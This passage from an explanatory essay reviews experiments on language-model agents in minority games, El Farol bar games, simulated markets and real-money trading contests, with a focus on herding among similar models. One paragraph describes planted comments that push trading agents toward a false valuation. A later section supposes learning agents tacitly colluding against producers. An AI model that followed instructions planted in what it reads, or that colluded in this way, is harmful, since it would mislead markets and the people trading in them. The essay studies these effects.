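In the 50% case with 100 agents, 30 of the 50 secondary agents buy and 20 sell on average. That leaves room for about 30 frontier agents among the sellers, so the other 20 frontier agents have to take the losing side. The advantage under sharing is 2e/f, which doesn't depend on q. Past the threshold, improving the model would therefore not increase the advantage, even with perfect coordination.

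Frontier agents could approach the sharing outcome without communicating if each sometimes replaced its choice with a private coin toss. How often they would need to do this depends on how many of them there are. In the example, they would have to toss a coin in at least 22% of rounds when their share is 30%, 67% when it is 50% and 96% when it is 90%, which would leave them using the model in at most 4% of rounds.

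### The pilot with 11 agents

Chong and colleagues tested the theory with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the secondary one. Each game had 11 agents and lasted 100 rounds, and they analysed the last 50. The agents were given the last three winning sides, their own recent choices and payoffs, and their total score, but were not told which model the others used. The researchers ran only two or three games for each mix of the two models.

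| Frontier agents | Frontier payoff | Secondary payoff | Difference | Herding predicts | Sharing predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

Eleven coin tossers would lose an average of about 0.25 per round. A lone frontier agent did better than that, while six frontier agents did much worse. All-secondary populations lost 0.26, close to the coin-toss level, and all-frontier populations lost 0.40.

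The results clearly fit herding better than sharing, but the measured threshold is much less certain. Chong and colleagues estimated e at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from separate parts of the data, which predicts a threshold of 0.14, and they measured 0.13. The prediction has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25. The measured value depends on treating an advantage of 0.05 or less as no advantage, and would be 0.17 with a cut-off of zero. The lone frontier agent's advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be due to chance.

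Chong and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the frontier agents shared a rule that ignored the crowd. With six frontier agents, this control predicts a difference of −0.28, almost the same as herding. Six agents out of 11 are a majority whenever they act together, so a clever rule doesn't help them. An advantage for a lone frontier agent would be the clearest sign that the model had detected a pattern, but that result is the noisiest. Across all the mixed games, frontier agents opposed the crowd's lean in 54% of cases, compared with predictions of 60% under herding and 50% under the control.

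In a second version, every agent received a private random number each round and could use or ignore it. The random numbers reduced the correlation between frontier agents from 0.24 to 0.01 in games with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 in games with six, but barely changed it in games with three. They didn't restore the frontier model's advantage, and the lone agent lost the advantage it had. With six frontier agents the difference was −0.24, a smaller loss than before, but that result comes from a single run.

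Few agents seem to have used the number like a coin toss, buying or selling according to whether it was below one half. Choices made that way would have matched the number every time. The frontier agents' choices matched it 58% of the time and the secondary agents' 52%, when chance alone would give 50%. Yet the secondary agents mentioned the number in 88% of their written explanations.

The pilot is reasonable evidence that copies of one model can crowd each other out, at least for this pair of models and this prompt. It can't show how quickly their advantage would disappear in a large population. If wins and losses changed how much each agent could trade, herding might partly correct itself, because a frontier group above the threshold would lose capital to the secondary agents until its share of all orders fell back to about the threshold.

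### Three AI agents and a bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 El Farol games of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four language-model agents in each. The bar had room for one or two. An agent scored a point for going when the bar wasn't overcrowded or for staying home when it was, and lost a point otherwise. Most agents' instructions gave them a personality, such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian.

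In games with four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 did so in 53.8%. Agents that each went with a probability of one half would overcrowd it in 31% of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models spot the same patterns and so act alike. But they acknowledge that personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs, so model size may not be the cause.

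Personality had a large effect on overcrowding. With three agents and room for one, cautious agents overcrowded the bar in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Agents that each attended at random with probability one-third would overcrowd it in 26% of rounds.

These figures can arise even when agents choose independently. Three independent agents who each went 80% of the time would overcrowd the bar in 90% of rounds. In the games where all agents had the same personality, their choices were only weakly correlated. They overcrowded the bar because they went too often, even though going usually lost them a point.

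The small groups affect the results in three ways. First, each agent's choice matters a great deal. With four agents and room for two, staying at home wins only if all three others go, so a self-interested agent has good reason to go. If everyone chooses at random and nobody can gain by changing their own probability, each goes 65% of the time and the bar is too full in 57% of rounds. By that standard, the smaller models did about as well as self-interested players would, and only the larger models did worse.

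Second, the random benchmark depends on group size. If 100 agents tossed coins to decide whether to go to a bar with room for 50, they would overcrowd it in 46% of rounds instead of 31%, although usually by only a few agents. At the self-interested equilibrium, the bar would be overcrowded in about 50% of rounds, so the two benchmarks nearly match.

Third, correlation does far more harm in large groups. If each pair of agents has a correlation of ρ and each agent goes with probability p, the variance of attendance is

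N p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.1 between agents raises the variance to 1.3 times that of independent agents in a group of four, and to 10.9 times in a group of 100. Mori and Johnson worry most that many similar agents will overload a power grid or computer network at once, and we can learn little about that danger from games with three or four agents.

They also sorted all 154 agents into three "tribes" by how often each agent went to the bar and how well it did. The largest tribe, with 48% of the agents, went in about 85% of rounds and usually found the bar overcrowded. But the agents came from different games, and the sorting method was set to produce three groups, so the tribes are types of behaviour rather than groups that formed within a game.

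Larger groups can have trouble too. Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran a game with ten copies of a small model and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see (*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*). The agents did worse overall as they saw more, though not with every increase. They tended to avoid the choices they saw others make, and agents that see the same choices will avoid them together. In Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment, groups of language-model agents with identical traffic reports also strayed from an even split more often than people did.

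### Markets with AI traders

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which traders can run out of money. Each trader is a language model that receives the price, its cash and share holdings, and a noisy estimate of the asset's value, then decides how much to buy or sell. The price moves with excess demand, and a market-maker charges a spread of 0.5%.

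Before running the market, Ross and colleagues tested how similarly different models trade. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and value could explain. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be.

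Correlated errors limit the benefit of having many traders. If the errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as traders are added, but the second doesn't. For the seven models, the variance was 0.021 with one model and could not fall below about 0.010 with any number of them. Ten models would bring it down to about 0.011, so adding hundreds more would hardly reduce it further.

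In the market itself, acting alike helped as long as the traders had good information. The asset's value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. The price stayed closer to this value when more of the traders were copies of a language model and fewer acted at random.

The result reversed when every trader read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. If the true value is 120, a trader who believes the comments estimates it at about 92 to 96 and sells at a price of 100, although the price ought to rise. When all traders were language models, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so this experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions in the text they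 read.

Each market simulation used copies of a single model, so the simulations don't directly test the paper's main claim that correlation between different capable models makes a market less stable. They do show that shared misinformation is dangerous.

Finite capital can also make traders act alike. According to Ross and colleagues, the main source of correlation common to all models was that agents started with identical portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times. The cap on holdings in the Wealth Game has a similar effect, because its trendsetters reach their limits together. If Ross and colleagues are right, giving traders different starting portfolios should reduce the correlation, even if they all use the same model.

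Language-model traders don't always behave like people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models in a standard laboratory market. The models mostly priced the asset close to its fundamental value, whether the market used a single model or mixed several. A simulation with language models could therefore miss bubbles that human traders would create.

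The outcome also depends on the kind of AI. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the researcher Sophia Kazinnik described simulated investors who could withdraw their money early. Q-learners strongly tended to withdraw too soon. Language models avoided this but failed to coordinate with one another. The situation is closer to a majority game than a minority game, because investors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to do the same.

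### Correlation is not collusion

In the minority game, collusion would mean that speculators deliberately trade less so that a profitable pattern lasts. Traders can act alike without colluding.

Suppose producers always buy 20 units more than they sell after a certain piece of information. Two speculators sell to them, and each earns, per unit sold, an amount equal to the surplus left after both have sold. If each sells 5 units, the remaining surplus is 10 and each earns 50. But if one sells 7.5 units while the other sells 5, the first earns about 56 and the second about 38. If both pursue their own interest, each ends up selling about 6.7 units and earning about 44.

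Holding back at 5 units is stable only if the speculators expect that anyone who trades more will suffer for it later. Learning agents could come to hold back without any agreement, by finding that larger orders reduce their later profits. The producers would then trade on worse terms, and the price would keep a pattern that competition would have weakened.

The correlation that Ross and colleagues measured doesn't show whether the speculators are colluding or competing, since both sell in either case. A test for collusion would have to compare profits with the competitive level and then make one trader increase its orders to see whether the others retaliate. The agents would also need to choose the size of their orders, because in the basic minority game everyone trades one unit in every round and so can't collude by trading less.

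### Live contests with real money

In the Alpha Arena contests, run by the company Nof1, language models trade in real markets with equal starting capital. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that each model received $10,000 and numerical market data, and traded without human intervention. In the first contest, six models traded cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025.

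The published results differ for the losing models. The table compares final balances from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* with those implied by the gains and losses in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*.

| Model | Benzinga | ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
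| Grok | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

By either count, the six models together lost more than a quarter of their money. Nof1 blamed trading costs for much of the losses in early runs, because the models traded often for small gains that fees wiped out. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude made 38. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the other models, and that Claude rarely did.

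A second contest, this time in stocks, lasted two weeks and ended on 3 December 2025. Grok 4.20 finished with about $11,060, and Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models* reports that it was the only model to make a profit. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, the two models that had made money in the first contest, were each down by about 40% soon after the close, according to Aigazine.

Such short records are very weak evidence of skill. Scholl and colleagues' formula gives the time needed to tell a good strategy from a lucky one. Under that formula, two traders' annual Sharpe ratios would have to differ by more than 9 for a 16-day contest to separate them with two standard deviations of confidence. By comparison, holding the S&P index has a ratio of about 0.5. And if each of six models had an even chance of losing money, four or more would lose money in about a third of contests.

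A leader could also lose its gains quickly. ForkLog reports that DeepSeek was at one point more than $13,000 ahead in the first contest but finished with a profit of $489. In the second contest, Grok 4.20 traded under four sets of instructions. Aigazine reports returns of 34.59% under one set and between 0.48% and 3.66% under the other three, so most of its success came from a single account.

The losses to trading costs are more informative, because a model that makes hundreds of trades pays hundreds of fees whether or not it is lucky. Judging anything else requires a longer record. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests for covering limited periods and assets, and for testing models rather than complete trading agents. Their Agent Market Arena runs continuously in several markets.

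In these contests, a model's capital grows and shrinks with its success, as speculators' capital does in *From Minority Games to real markets*, so a model that loses money has less to trade with. But accounts of $10,000 are far too small to move the prices of major cryptocurrencies or stocks. The models therefore compete on the leaderboard without affecting one another's trades, and the contests can't show what would happen if the same models managed a large share of the market's money.
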